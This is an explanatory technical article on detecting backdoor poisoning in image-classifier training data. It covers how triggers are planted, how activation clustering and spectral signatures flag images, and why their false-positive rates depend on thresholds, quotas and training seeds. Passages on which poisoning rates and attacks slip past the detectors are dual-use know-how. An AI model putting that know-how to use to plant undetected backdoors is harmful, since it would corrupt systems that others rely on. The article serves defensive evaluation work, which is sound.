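# False-positive rates of poisoning detectors on clean data: why benign images are flagged and how to measure the effect of the training seed

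## Poisoned training data, detectors and false positives

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An attacker who can add altered or mislabelled examples to a training set can change what the trained model does without directly modifying the model or the training code. Organisations are exposed to this because few of them produce all their own data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) lists crowdsourced work, online reviews, tweets and records of customer behaviour as typical sources. Much of the research concerns poisoning that installs a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular pattern is present.

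Poisoning detectors search a training set for poisoned samples so that a defender can remove them. They also flag images in clean data, and the number flagged can depend on the random seed used in training. Anyone who runs such a detector, or reads a paper about one, needs to know its false-positive rate and how far to trust that figure.

### How a backdoor gets into a network

Most of the published numbers come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs for testing image classifiers. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Of these, 50,000 are for training, with 5,000 in each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck).

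In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) poisoned CIFAR-10 by painting a bright 3-by-3-pixel square near the bottom-right corner of some training images and changing their labels to airplane. The square is the trigger, and airplane is the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to predict. At a poisoning rate of 1% (500 images), networks trained on the poisoned data classified 91.7% of test images carrying the square as airplanes, whatever the images showed, compared with 3.9% for networks trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell only slightly, from 77.9% to 76.8%.

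A network learns a backdoor because training rewards it for using whatever predicts the label, and a bright square that nearly always comes with the label "airplane" predicts it very well. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used only 250 poisoned samples to get about 90% of CIFAR-10 test images containing the trigger misclassified.

The attack goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which tested it on handwritten digits and American road signs. A backdoored network labelled a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. On clean digits, the error of the single-target backdoored networks was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a normal network. The usual quality check, accuracy on held-out images, therefore misses the attack, because those images do not carry the trigger.

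*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dirty-label attacks like the one above, in which the attacker changes the label, from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters the image but leaves a plausible label. A person checking labels by eye is unlikely to catch a clean-label attack.

### Why defenders look at activations

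A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The activations of layer $i$ for an image are the numbers $a_i$ that the layer outputs; many papers call them features or representations. The last layer turns the previous layer's activations into a probability for each class. In Tamang's CIFAR-10 network, the inspected layer outputs 8,192 numbers per image, so a class of 5,000 images gives a table of 5,000 rows and 8,192 columns. Detectors of this family use only this table, not the images.

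Chen and colleagues argue that poisoning should be visible in the layers just before the output, because the network labels a genuine airplane and a frog with a bright square "airplane" for different reasons. It recognises airplane features in the first image, and frog features plus the trigger in the second. Gu and colleagues had already seen a similar difference in their road-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. Tran and colleagues also tried their detector directly on the pixels, but it failed because ordinary photographs vary so much that a small mark doesn't stand out. Training amplifies the mark because it is useful for classification.

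Defenders search one class at a time because the poisoned images share one label. In Tamang's 1% attack, the airplane class grows to about 5,500 images, with roughly 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones. The poisoned images make up 1% of the dataset but 9% of the class.

A clean class can also contain several populations. Krizhevsky notes that "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs. In *SCR*, a recent detector, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe this ordinary variation within a class as a persistent difficulty for the whole field, since statistics computed over a class may flag harmless differences as suspicious.

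### From suspect data to a cleaned dataset

The detectors share a workflow:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way, backdoor and all.
2. Pass every training image through that network and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Take the images class by class, and either give each one a score for how far it departs from the rest or divide the class into groups.
4. Flag the images with the highest scores, or those in a group that looks suspicious.
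5. Remove the flagged images and train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Spectral signatures (Tran et al.) scores images, while activation clustering (Chen et al.) divides them into groups. Tran et al. sort images by their label in the dataset, but the pseudocode of Chen et al. sorts them by the label the network predicts, so the two methods put a misclassified image in different classes. This small difference can matter when someone tries to reproduce a count.

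In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this the post-hoc workflow and criticise it because the defender lets the attack succeed and then hopes it has left a visible trace. They prefer to interfere with training so that the trace has to appear. Yang and colleagues still follow the older workflow (train, extract, flag, remove and retrain), but add a small set of trusted images, 30 per class by default.

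Step 3 produces a result even when the data is clean. Every class has a most unusual image, and Chen and colleagues point out that their clustering algorithm splits any class in two, poisoned or not. The outcome therefore depends on the rule in step 4. When that rule wrongly flags clean data, the defender loses training images and model accuracy, and an analyst may spend days looking for an attacker who does not exist. When Qi and colleagues ran both methods on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and retrained, accuracy fell from 94.1% with no defence to 91.3% after spectral signatures and 91.6% after activation clustering.

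### Counting right and wrong flags

If the tester knows which images carry poison, each image falls into one of four boxes. A flagged poisoned image is a true positive (TP) and a missed one a false negative (FN). A flagged clean image is a false positive (FP), and a clean image that the detector leaves alone is a true negative (TN). The usual rates follow from the counts:

- True-positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN), the share of poisoned images that the detector catches.
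- False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of clean images that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged images that really are poisoned.

Here are three runs with invented counts, each on 50,000 training images.

| Run | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 poisoned images | 450 | 50 | 990 | 48,510 | 90% | 2% | 31% |
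| No poison, some images flagged | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 49,000 | undefined | 2% | 0% |
| No poison, nothing flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | undefined | 0% | undefined |

In the run with poison, more than two thirds of the flagged images are clean even though the FPR is only 2%, because clean images outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1. The same imbalance lowers the precision of real detectors. Against a corner-patch attack at 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report a TPR of 98.20% and an FPR of 1.02%. At those rates, the detector flags about 491 poisoned images and 505 clean ones, a precision of just under one half.

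On clean data, TPR is always undefined because it divides by the number of poisoned images, which is zero. Precision divides by the number of flagged images, so it is undefined if the detector flags nothing and zero if it flags anything, whether one image or ten thousand. FPR divides by the number of clean images, which is the whole dataset, so it always has a value. Tamang explains this beneath a table of results, and Qi and colleagues print a dash for TPR and a number for FPR in their rows without poison. A paper that leaves FPR out of its clean-data row omits the only one of the three rates that measures how much of the dataset the detector flagged.

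FPR describes one training run. The run-level false-alarm rate is the share of clean training runs in which the detector flags at least one image. Suppose a defender trains ten networks on the same clean 50,000 images. One detector flags 1,500 images in a single run and none in the other nine, while another flags 150 images in every run. Both have an average FPR of 0.3%, but the run-level false-alarm rate is 10% for the first and 100% for the second. They call for different responses, because the second wrongly flags a little clean data in every run, while the first flags nothing in nine runs and enough in one run to look like a serious attack. Activation clustering behaved like the first detector in Tamang's tests, flagging about 3% of clean CIFAR-10 with two training seeds and nothing with three others.

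### What a seed controls

The training program draws the network's starting weights at random, shuffles the order of the images, and often crops or flips them at random. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator and so fixes all the draws that come from it. Training with a different seed produces a different network, usually with much the same accuracy. Tamang's five clean CIFAR-10 networks, trained with seeds 0 to 4, had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points in test accuracy. But networks with similar accuracy can have different activations, and the detector uses only the activations.

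Seed numbers have no meaningful order, so seed 4 is no further from seed 0 than seed 1 is. No seed is typical, so a single run cannot represent the others.

Chance can enter a run at several places, each of which may need its own seed. In the software library PyTorch, the component that loads the images can use worker processes and a separate random generator, and the documentation has separate instructions for seeding them. The detector may also draw random numbers. Tamang, for example, seeds the step that compresses the activations before clustering. Even then, a seed does not identify a run by itself. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across releases of the library, across platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. "Seed 0" may therefore produce different networks on two machines, and a flag count that someone else cannot reproduce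 is not necessarily a mistake.

### Why a test needs a clean control

A clean control is a run of the whole procedure, including training, on data assumed to contain no poison. Feeding clean images to a network that has already learned a backdoor is not a clean control, because the activations still come from a backdoored network, which a defender with clean data would never have.

A detector's FPR on the clean images in a poisoned dataset can be higher or lower than its FPR on unpoisoned data, so the first can't substitute for the second. Qi and colleagues ran spectral signatures three times in each setting on CIFAR-10. It flagged 4.2% of the clean images under a corner-patch attack and 15.0% when the data contained no poison. Yang and colleagues' detector had an average FPR of 1.96% across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 but flagged nothing on the unpoisoned data. Their method first compares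 the classes with one another and examines individual images only in a class that stands out, and without an attack no class stood out far enough.

A test on poisoned data shows how a detector performs when there is poison to find, but in practice a defender does not know whether the data is poisoned. Yang and colleagues include this uncertainty in their threat model, which specifies what the attacker and defender can know and do. If the defender's data happens to be clean, the only relevant error rate is the one measured on a clean control.

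On a benchmark like CIFAR-10, the word "assumed" in the definition means only that the tester has added no poison. Some photographs may still be poorly chosen or wrongly labelled. If a detector flags a truck mislabelled as "automobile", this counts as a false positive, even though the person cleaning the dataset might want to know about it.

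## How clustering detectors flag images in a clean class

Activation clustering splits every class in two, so its false positives come from the rule used to decide whether one of the two groups is poison. Chen and colleagues proposed three such rules, which give different results on the clean classes in their paper.

### From activations to two clusters

Chen and colleagues record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. Earlier layers respond to low-level features of an image, which are less likely to reveal poison. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, detection improved when they left those layers out.

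Within each class, the procedure then reduces every image's activations to ten numbers, because distances separate near points from far ones less well as the number of dimensions grows. Chen and colleagues use independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the data depart most from a bell curve. They found it more effective than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest spread. Reducing to six or fourteen numbers gave roughly the same results as ten. Tamang also reduces to ten but uses PCA, so two papers that both report "activation clustering" may cluster quite different points.

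The next step is k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a number of groups (k) fixed in advance, here two. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a recent defence that uses activation clustering as one of its components, gives the quantity that k-means minimises for one class:

$$\min_{C_1, C_2} \; \sum_{k=1}^{2} \; \sum_{a_j \in C_k} \lVert a_j - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

Here $a_j$ is the row of numbers for image $j$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two clusters, and $\mu_k$ is the mean of cluster $k$. K-means starts with two centres placed at random, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Chen and colleagues tried three other clustering methods and kept k-means for its speed and accuracy.

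### Why k-means splits a clean class

The formula cannot return "one group" as an answer. Going from one centre to two lowers the sum for any set of points that are not all identical, so k-means always finds a split. The reduction can be large even when the data has no subgroups. For example, suppose a single population follows a bell curve with variance 1 along one axis. If k-means cuts it at the mean, each half has a variance of $1 - 2/\pi$, or about 0.36, so the split removes about 64% of the squared distance along that axis.

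Where the clustering divides a class depends on how its points are distributed. *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019) covers the symmetric case, where the two best centres mirror each other and the boundary passes through the middle, leaving half of the points on each side. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, describe the same tendency in activation clustering: k-means tends to split one homogeneous group into two clusters of equal size. The size of the smaller cluster can therefore help distinguish poisoned classes from clean ones, since a class with 10% poison should split about 10/90 and a class with none about 50/50.

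But the activations of a clean class can be asymmetric. Suppose they form one population with a long tail on one side, with density $e^{-x}$ for positive $x$. K-means with two clusters then cuts the population at $x \approx 1.59$, with about 20% of it beyond the cut. The class contains neither poison nor subgroups, yet k-means splits it much as it would split a class in which a fifth of the images were poisoned. Real classes also contain subgroups, and Guo and colleagues observe that benign classes break into several clusters.

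### The relative-size rule

The minority cluster is the smaller of the two groups. If class $c$ has $n_c$ images and its minority cluster $m_c$ has $|m_c|$ of them, the rule computes the minority share and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$r_c = \frac{|m_c|}{n_c}, \qquad \text{flag every image in } m_c \text{ if } r_c \le \tau$$

The detector doesn't flag a class if its minority cluster is larger than the threshold. Chen and colleagues found that k-means separated poisoned from legitimate activations more than 99% of the time, so the minority cluster's share of a poisoned class is close to the share of poison in it. They suggest setting the threshold at the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned. Tamang uses 0.35 by default and explains that without a threshold the method would report a spurious minority cluster in every clean class. The threshold reduces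 false positives on clean data but, as Tamang notes, doesn't eliminate them.

A defender can't just lower the guard until no clean class is flagged, because the detector would then miss heavier attacks too. Even a guard of 0.35 is too low for some attacks. At a poisoning rate of 10%, Tamang relabelled 5,000 images as airplanes, which doubled the airplane class and made half of it poison. The minority share was well above 0.35, so the detector flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of test images carrying the trigger. At a rate of 5%, poison made up a third of the class, just under the guard, and the detector caught 96% of it.

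Guo and colleagues found the same sharp drop in detection on handwritten digits, with a threshold they had tuned on clean data. Activation clustering caught 99% of the poisoned samples when they made up 26% of the class and none when they made up 36%, although the two clusters were still almost perfectly separable. They could not find a size threshold that worked at every poisoning rate.

### The silhouette rule

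The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For image $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other images in its own cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance to the images in the other cluster. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

and the score of the class, $S_c$, is the average of $s(i)$ over its images. It can run from −1 to 1. If an image is on average 9 units from its own cluster and 10 from the other, it scores 0.10, and if the 9 falls to 8.5, it scores 0.15. The thresholds under discussion therefore separate clusters that overlap heavily from clusters that overlap slightly less.

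Chen and colleagues reason that two clusters fit a poisoned class better than one, so a high score suggests poison and the detector should flag the smaller cluster. They recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for a defender with no trusted data to calibrate on. The score averages over images, so the larger cluster dominates it when the split is uneven, which is the case a defender cares about.

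### Exclusionary reclassification

The remaining rule uses the network's own judgement of the images. The defender removes a suspicious cluster, trains a new network on everything else and asks it to classify the removed images. Let $l$ be the number that the new network assigns to the label they carry in the dataset, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class:

$$\text{ExRe} = \frac{l}{p}, \qquad \text{flag the cluster if } \text{ExRe} < T$$

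Chen and colleagues recommend $T = 1$. If the removed cluster holds 500 frog images with a bright square, all labeled "airplane", a network that has never seen the square paired with that label classifies most of them as frogs, so the score is close to zero. If the cluster instead holds 2,000 ordinary automobile images, and the new network classifies 1,700 as automobiles and 120 as trucks, the score is 1,700/120, or about 14, and the cluster stays.

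A clean cluster can fail this test if it contains nearly all the images of one kind of object in the class. If the defender removes every SUV from "automobile", a network retrained without them might classify most SUVs as trucks. The test is also unlikely to catch clean-label attacks, because the retrained network would probably assign the poisoned images the labels they already have.

Each test requires another training run and classification of the removed images. A defender who tests one cluster per class separately on CIFAR-10 trains ten extra networks for every network under examination. Repeating this for ten seeds would require 110 networks in total, including the ten under examination.

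### Ten clean classes under each rule

Chen and colleagues applied the rules to poisoned and clean versions of ten classes. Seven come from MNIST (the digits 0 to 5, and a merged class of 7, 8 and 9), two from LISA (a set of American traffic signs), and one from a collection of film reviews. These are their figures for the clean versions, with the verdicts from a 35% size guard and a silhouette threshold of 0.10.

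| Clean class | Minority share | Silhouette | ExRe | 35% size guard | Silhouette above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 47% | 0.08 | 15.18 | clear | clear |
| Digit 1 | 42% | 0.11 | 8.92 | clear | flagged |
| Digit 2 | 43% | 0.08 | 8.35 | clear | clear |
| Digit 3 | 44% | 0.08 | 6.49 | clear | clear |
| Digit 4 | 30% | 0.09 | 15.47 | flagged | clear |
| Digit 5 | 37% | 0.08 | 9.40 | clear | clear |
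| Digits 7, 8, 9 merged | 30% | 0.11 | 23.74 | flagged | flagged |
| Speed-limit signs | 37% | 0.11 | 3.54 | clear | flagged |
| Warning signs | 45% | 0.09 | 5.83 | clear | clear |
| Negative reviews | 44% | 0.07 | 315.5 | clear | clear |

A 35% guard flags two of the ten clean classes, and a 40% guard would flag four, because two more have minority shares of 37%. Lowering the guard below 30% would clear all ten, but the poisoned version of the warning-sign class had a minority share of 29%. That leaves one percentage point between the lowest clean class and the highest poisoned one. The merged class may have split 30/70 because k-means separated one of its three digits from the other two, though the paper doesn't check this.

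The silhouette scores of clean and poisoned classes overlap. A threshold of 0.10 flags three clean classes, which all score 0.11, and misses the poisoned warning signs, which score 0.09. A threshold of 0.15 flags no clean class but misses three poisoned ones, which score 0.09, 0.10 and 0.13. Chen and colleagues write that a class consistently scored higher when poisoned than when clean, which would help a defender who has a clean copy to compare with. However, their warning signs scored 0.09 whether poisoned or clean.

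Exclusionary reclassification is the only one of the three rules that makes no errors. Its lowest clean score is 3.54 and its highest poisoned score is 0.13, so the threshold of 1 separates the two groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that this rule is the best.

The margin is somewhat uncertain because some of the published figures contradict each other. The new network reportedly gave 100% of the removed warning signs their original label, yet a score of 5.83 means that at least one image went to another class for every six that kept their label. The same contradiction appears for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. Even a fairly large error would not change the verdicts, since all ten scores are well above 1. The new network also classified some clean clusters less accurately than their scores suggest. It gave only 57% of the removed 5s their correct label, but the cluster still scored 9.40 because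 the errors were spread across several classes.

Chen and colleagues give one figure per class and don't mention repeated training runs or seeds, so we can't tell whether the two classes at 37% would fall below 35% in another run, or whether the two at 30% would rise above it. It is also unclear whether differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in silhouette score would persist. The table is good evidence that clean classes can split unevenly, but not of how often a particular class does so.

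### What software calls activation clustering

Software libraries implement these rules with different defaults. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* has a "smaller" rule that labels the smaller cluster as poisonous, regardless of its size. This rule would flag the minority cluster in each of the ten clean classes above and remove, on average, 40% of each class. The library can also recheck suspicious clusters with exclusionary reclassification.

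The default rule in TrojanVision's *training_filtering* first compares the silhouette score with a threshold of 0.1, and applies a 35% size test only when the score is above it. Of the ten clean classes, only the merged digits fail both tests. BackdoorBench's *defense.ac* lets the user choose among four criteria: smaller cluster, relative size, distance and silhouette scores.

Activation clustering produces zero, one, two, three or ten false alarms on the same ten clean classes, depending on the rule and threshold. A published false-positive rate for the method therefore means little unless the paper also states both.

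### False positives arrive a cluster at a time

Under all three rules, the detector either flags a whole minority cluster or leaves the class alone. With a size guard, the FPR on a clean dataset of $N$ images is

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c \,:\, r_c \le \tau} |m_c|$$

The sum includes only classes whose smaller cluster holds a share of images below the guard. With a 35% guard, a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images adds at most 1,750 images, or 3.5 percentage points of FPR. The silhouette rule has no size limit of its own, so one clean class can add up to 2,500 images, or 5 points.

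Suppose a detector flags any cluster that holds less than 35% of its class. In one training run, a clean class splits 64/36, so its minority cluster has 1,800 images and the detector flags nothing. The tester trains again with a different seed, and 100 images near the boundary move to the other cluster. The minority cluster now has 1,700 images, or 34% of the class, and the detector flags all of them. Moving 2% of one class has raised the FPR from 0 to 3.4%.

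If the share fell further, to 20%, the class would look much more like a poisoned one, but the detector would flag only 1,000 images. A class therefore adds the most false positives when it is just under the guard, where the evidence of poison is weakest. One such class adds about as much as the roughly 3% that Tamang measured with two seeds out of five.

### How a silhouette threshold of 0.10 fared on other data

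In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the recommended silhouette thresholds on harder data. They ran activation clustering on 20 classes of ILSVRC2012, a large set of everyday photographs, and on the 43 classes of GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. With a threshold of 0.10, the method marked 38–40% of the clean photograph classes and 60–62% of the clean sign classes as infected.

On the photographs, the detector also found only about half of the infected classes at that threshold, so it did little better than chance. Raising the threshold to 0.15 nearly eliminated false alarms on the photographs, but it nearly eliminated detections too. On the traffic signs, the detector still marked about 19% of clean classes at 0.15, but only 3% of infected ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlapping scores, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.14 for both clean and infected classes.

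These rates are per class, and they do not come from a clean control, because each clean class was in a network that had learned a backdoor in another class. Wang and colleagues were also promoting a rival detector.

In an earlier study of the same traffic signs, *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) got a very different result. They trained 1,376 networks with ordinary backdoors, and activation clustering produced no false positives at a threshold that caught 95% of infected classes. With their own attack, which makes poisoned activations mix with clean ones, the false-positive rate at the same detection rate rose to 77.5%. They chose each threshold after seeing which classes were infected, which a real defender can't do, and this may explain part of the gap between the two papers. A defender can't use either result to predict how a threshold of 0.10 will perform on new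 data.

### Testing whether a class is one group or two

Guo and colleagues try to avoid forcing a split by replacing k-means with DBSCAN, which builds clusters from dense regions and finds the number of clusters itself. A homogeneous class can then form a single cluster, but a varied clean class still forms several. To tell these clusters from poisoned ones, the detector subtracts the mean activation of some trusted images of the same class from a cluster's mean activation, and adds the difference to the activations of trusted images from other classes. If the network then assigns most of those images to the class under examination, the cluster probably carries a trigger, because natural variation shouldn't have that effect. Guo and colleagues set the detection threshold to accept a false-positive rate of about 5%.

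SCAn, the detector that Tang and colleagues introduced, asks whether two groups describe a class better than one. It treats the activations of an image as the sum of an identity, which all images of the class share, and a variation, such as pose or lighting:

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

The main assumption is that the variation $\varepsilon$ follows the same distribution in every class, a normal distribution with covariance matrix $S_\varepsilon$. The detector estimates $S_\varepsilon$ from a small set of clean images. For each class it then fits two descriptions of the data:

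- One group, a single normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$.
- Two groups, a mixture of two normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same covariance $S_\varepsilon$.

To fit the two-group description, SCAn assigns the images to groups at random, estimates the two means, moves each image to the group that suits it better, and repeats until the groups settle. The test statistic compares the likelihoods of the two descriptions:

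$$J_t = -2 \log \frac{P(\text{class } t \mid \text{one group})}{P(\text{class } t \mid \text{two groups})}$$

With a shared covariance, this reduces to a sum over images. Each term is the image's squared distance to the single mean minus its squared distance to the mean of its own group, both measured in units of normal variation. The sum is close to the reduction in squared distance from splitting a class with k-means, so it has the same weakness. Two groups fit a clean class better than one does, so $J_t$ is positive.

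SCAn deals with this by comparing the classes with one another. It takes the median of $J_t$ over all classes and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of a class from that median:

$$J_t^* = \frac{|J_t - \text{median}(J)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}(J)}$$

The paper standardises $J_t$, but this changes every class in the same way and cancels out. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. SCAn reports a class as contaminated when $J_t^*$ exceeds $e^2 \approx 7.39$, so if all classes gain about equally from a second group, it reports none of them.

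Whether a clean class exceeds the cut-off depends partly on the other classes. If the median of $J$ is 100 and the MAD is 5, the cut-off lies about 55 above the median, and a clean class with $J = 140$ is not flagged. If another training run leaves that class unchanged but makes the others more alike, so that the MAD falls to 3, the cut-off drops to about 33 above the median and SCAn flags the same class. As printed, the formula would also flag a class that gains unusually little from a second group, because it uses the absolute difference from the median. Wang and colleagues, whose detector uses a similar index, avoid this by considering only classes above the median.

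Tang and colleagues state with more than $1 - 10^{-9}$ confidence that a class above the cut-off is contaminated. That figure assumes that the statistic is normally distributed across clean classes. When Wang and colleagues ran SCAn, it marked between 4% and 7% of clean classes as infected, again in networks that had learned a backdoor in another class, so a false-alarm rate of one in a billion is not credible. Checking the rate over many clean runs could also be slow, since Guo and colleagues report that SCAn needed more than seven days to examine one training set on a network with 9,216 activations per image.

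## How spectral detectors flag a fixed share of clean images

In its published form, spectral signatures removes a fixed number of images from every class, whether or not the class contains poisoned images. The defender chooses that number before seeing any scores, so this choice determines the false-positive rate on clean data, and the training seed affects only which images the detector flags. Activation clustering, by contrast, flags nothing in a clean dataset when no class splits unevenly enough.

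### Scoring images along one direction

Tran and colleagues take the images of one class and subtract the class's mean activations from each of them. They then find the direction along which the centred activations spread out most. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations of image $i$, $\hat{R}$ the class mean, and $M$ the table whose rows are $R(x_i) - \hat{R}$. The direction of greatest spread is the top right singular vector of $M$, written $v$, which is the same as the first component in a principal component analysis. Each image's score is its squared position along that direction:

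$$\tau_i = \left( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \right)^2$$

An image 3 units from the mean along $v$, on either side, scores 9. An image can be far from the mean in some other direction and still score close to zero.

Tran and colleagues also tried two simpler scores, the length of an image's activation vector and its position along a random direction. Poisoned and clean images overlapped on both scores but separated clearly along $v$. The detector worked on many of the network's later layers, and the published results use the layer where it removed the most poisoned images on average.

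The detector ranks the images in each class by score and removes the top $1.5\,\varepsilon$ images, where $\varepsilon$ is the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned images. The factor of 1.5 allows for a few clean images outranking the poisoned ones. The algorithm does not check whether the highest scores in a class are high enough to be suspicious.

### What the separability lemma promises

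The method has a mathematical justification, which treats a poisoned class as a mixture of two populations. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the images comes from a clean distribution $D$ and a share $\varepsilon$ from a poisoned distribution $W$, so that $F = (1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon W$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a share and must be below one half, whereas in the algorithm it is a count.) Let $\mu_F$ be the mean of the mixture and $v$ its direction of greatest variance. Tran and colleagues call $D$ and $W$ $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable if some cut-off $t > 0$ satisfies both of these conditions:

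$$\Pr_{X \sim D}\big[\,|\langle X - \mu_F, v\rangle| > t\,\big] < \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr_{X \sim W}\big[\,|\langle X - \mu_F, v\rangle| < t\,\big] < \varepsilon$$

In words, few clean images lie further than $t$ from the mean along $v$, and few poisoned images lie closer than $t$. The lemma gives a condition that guarantees this. Suppose that neither population has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and that their means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are far enough apart:

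$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

$D$ and $W$ are $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable if their means are far enough apart relative to $\sigma$, and the required distance grows as the poison gets rarer. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the means must be at least $\sqrt{60}\,\sigma$ (about $7.7\sigma$) apart. At 1%, they must be at least about $24.5\sigma$ apart.

The proof depends on what a second population does to the covariance of the class. Writing $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$, the covariance of the mixture is

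$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds variance only along the line joining the two means. At the smallest distance the lemma allows, it adds $6(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$, which is at least three times the largest variance of either population in any direction. The direction of greatest variance must therefore point largely along that line, and the poisoned images lie far out on it.

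Even then, some clean images can score highly. In a class with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, $\varepsilon$ is 1/11, so the definition allows up to about 450 clean images beyond the cut-off.

The lemma does not apply to a class without poison, because its condition requires a minimum distance between the clean and poisoned means, and a clean class has no poisoned mean. The required distance grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. The lemma shows that distant poison produces high scores, but not that high scores imply poison. Every class has a direction of greatest variance, and images at its ends can score high even if the class is clean.

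The mathematics also doesn't require $W$ to come from an attacker. If the SUVs in "automobile" were rare and far enough from the other cars, they would satisfy the condition and receive the highest scores. A conference reviewer of the paper by Tran and colleagues similarly objected that a class such as "mammals" might contain bears, dogs and cats. After the reply, the reviewer was still concerned that Tran and colleagues had not tested benign outliers or strongly multimodal classes.

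In the paper's one experiment on mixed classes, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added automobiles labelled as pets. The detector removed every poisoned automobile in all eight tests, so ordinary variety within a class does not always hide an attack. The experiment doesn't show what happens to the cats and dogs when there is no attack, though the quota determines how many the detector would remove.

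### A false-positive rate chosen in advance

Suppose a defender expects at most 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. The target class is unknown, so the detector allows for 500 in each class and removes 1.5 times that number, or 750 per class. If the data is clean, all 7,500 images removed across the ten classes are false positives, which is 15% of the 50,000 training images.

For $C$ classes, $N$ images and an expected number $k$ of poisoned images per class, the clean-data rate is

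$$\text{FPR} = \frac{1.5\,k\,C}{N}$$

as long as every class has at least $1.5k$ images. Nothing in the formula depends on the network, the layer, the photographs or the seed. A defender who expects 50 poisoned images gets 1.5%, and one who expects 1,000 gets 30%. The run-level false-alarm rate is 100% in both cases, because the detector flags something in every run.

Software defaults can make the quota very large. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox sets the expected share of poison to 0.33 and the multiplier to 1.5, which gives a quota of 49.5% of each class. A user who runs the detector on clean CIFAR-10 with these defaults should expect it to flag nearly 25,000 images.

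The detector can also fill its quota with clean images when the data is poisoned. The attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) produces poisoned images whose activations lie close to those of clean ones. In the paper's test, the detector received the identity of the poisoned class and a quota of 135 images, although the data contained only 100 poisoned images. For most pairs of source and target class, all 135 flagged images were clean.

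### Reproducing a published column from the quota

A detector's quota can almost completely determine its published false-positive rate. In Qi and colleagues' tests, spectral signatures flagged 15.0% of clean images when there was no attack but only 4.2% under a corner-patch attack, because the two settings had different quotas.

Under the rule in an appendix to the paper by Qi and colleagues, the defender removes from every class 1.5 times the amount of poison or half the class, whichever is smaller. The printed formula expresses the amount of poison as a share of the dataset, but the published figures fit only if it is a number of images. The number of images removed for each attack is therefore calculated from the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know.

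Given the quota, the rest is subtraction. The number of poisoned images caught comes from the published true-positive rates.

| Data | Poisoned images | Quota per class | Flagged in total | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged | Calculated FPR | Published FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0 | 750 | 7,500 | 0 | 7,500 of 50,000 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Corner patch, 0.3% poison | 150 | 225 | 2,250 | 150 | 2,100 of 49,850 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
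| SIG, 2% poison | 1,000 | 1,500 | 15,000 | 990 | 14,010 of 49,000 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| WaNet, 5% poison | 2,500 | half the class | 25,000 | 2,180 | 22,820 of 47,500 | 48.0% | 48.0% |

At 5% poisoning, the quota would be 3,750 images per class, which is more than half of any class. The detector can remove at most half of each class, so it removes half the dataset. Without this cap, the FPR would have been about 74%. After retraining on the remaining images, the network had 87.4% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 93.0% for the undefended network.

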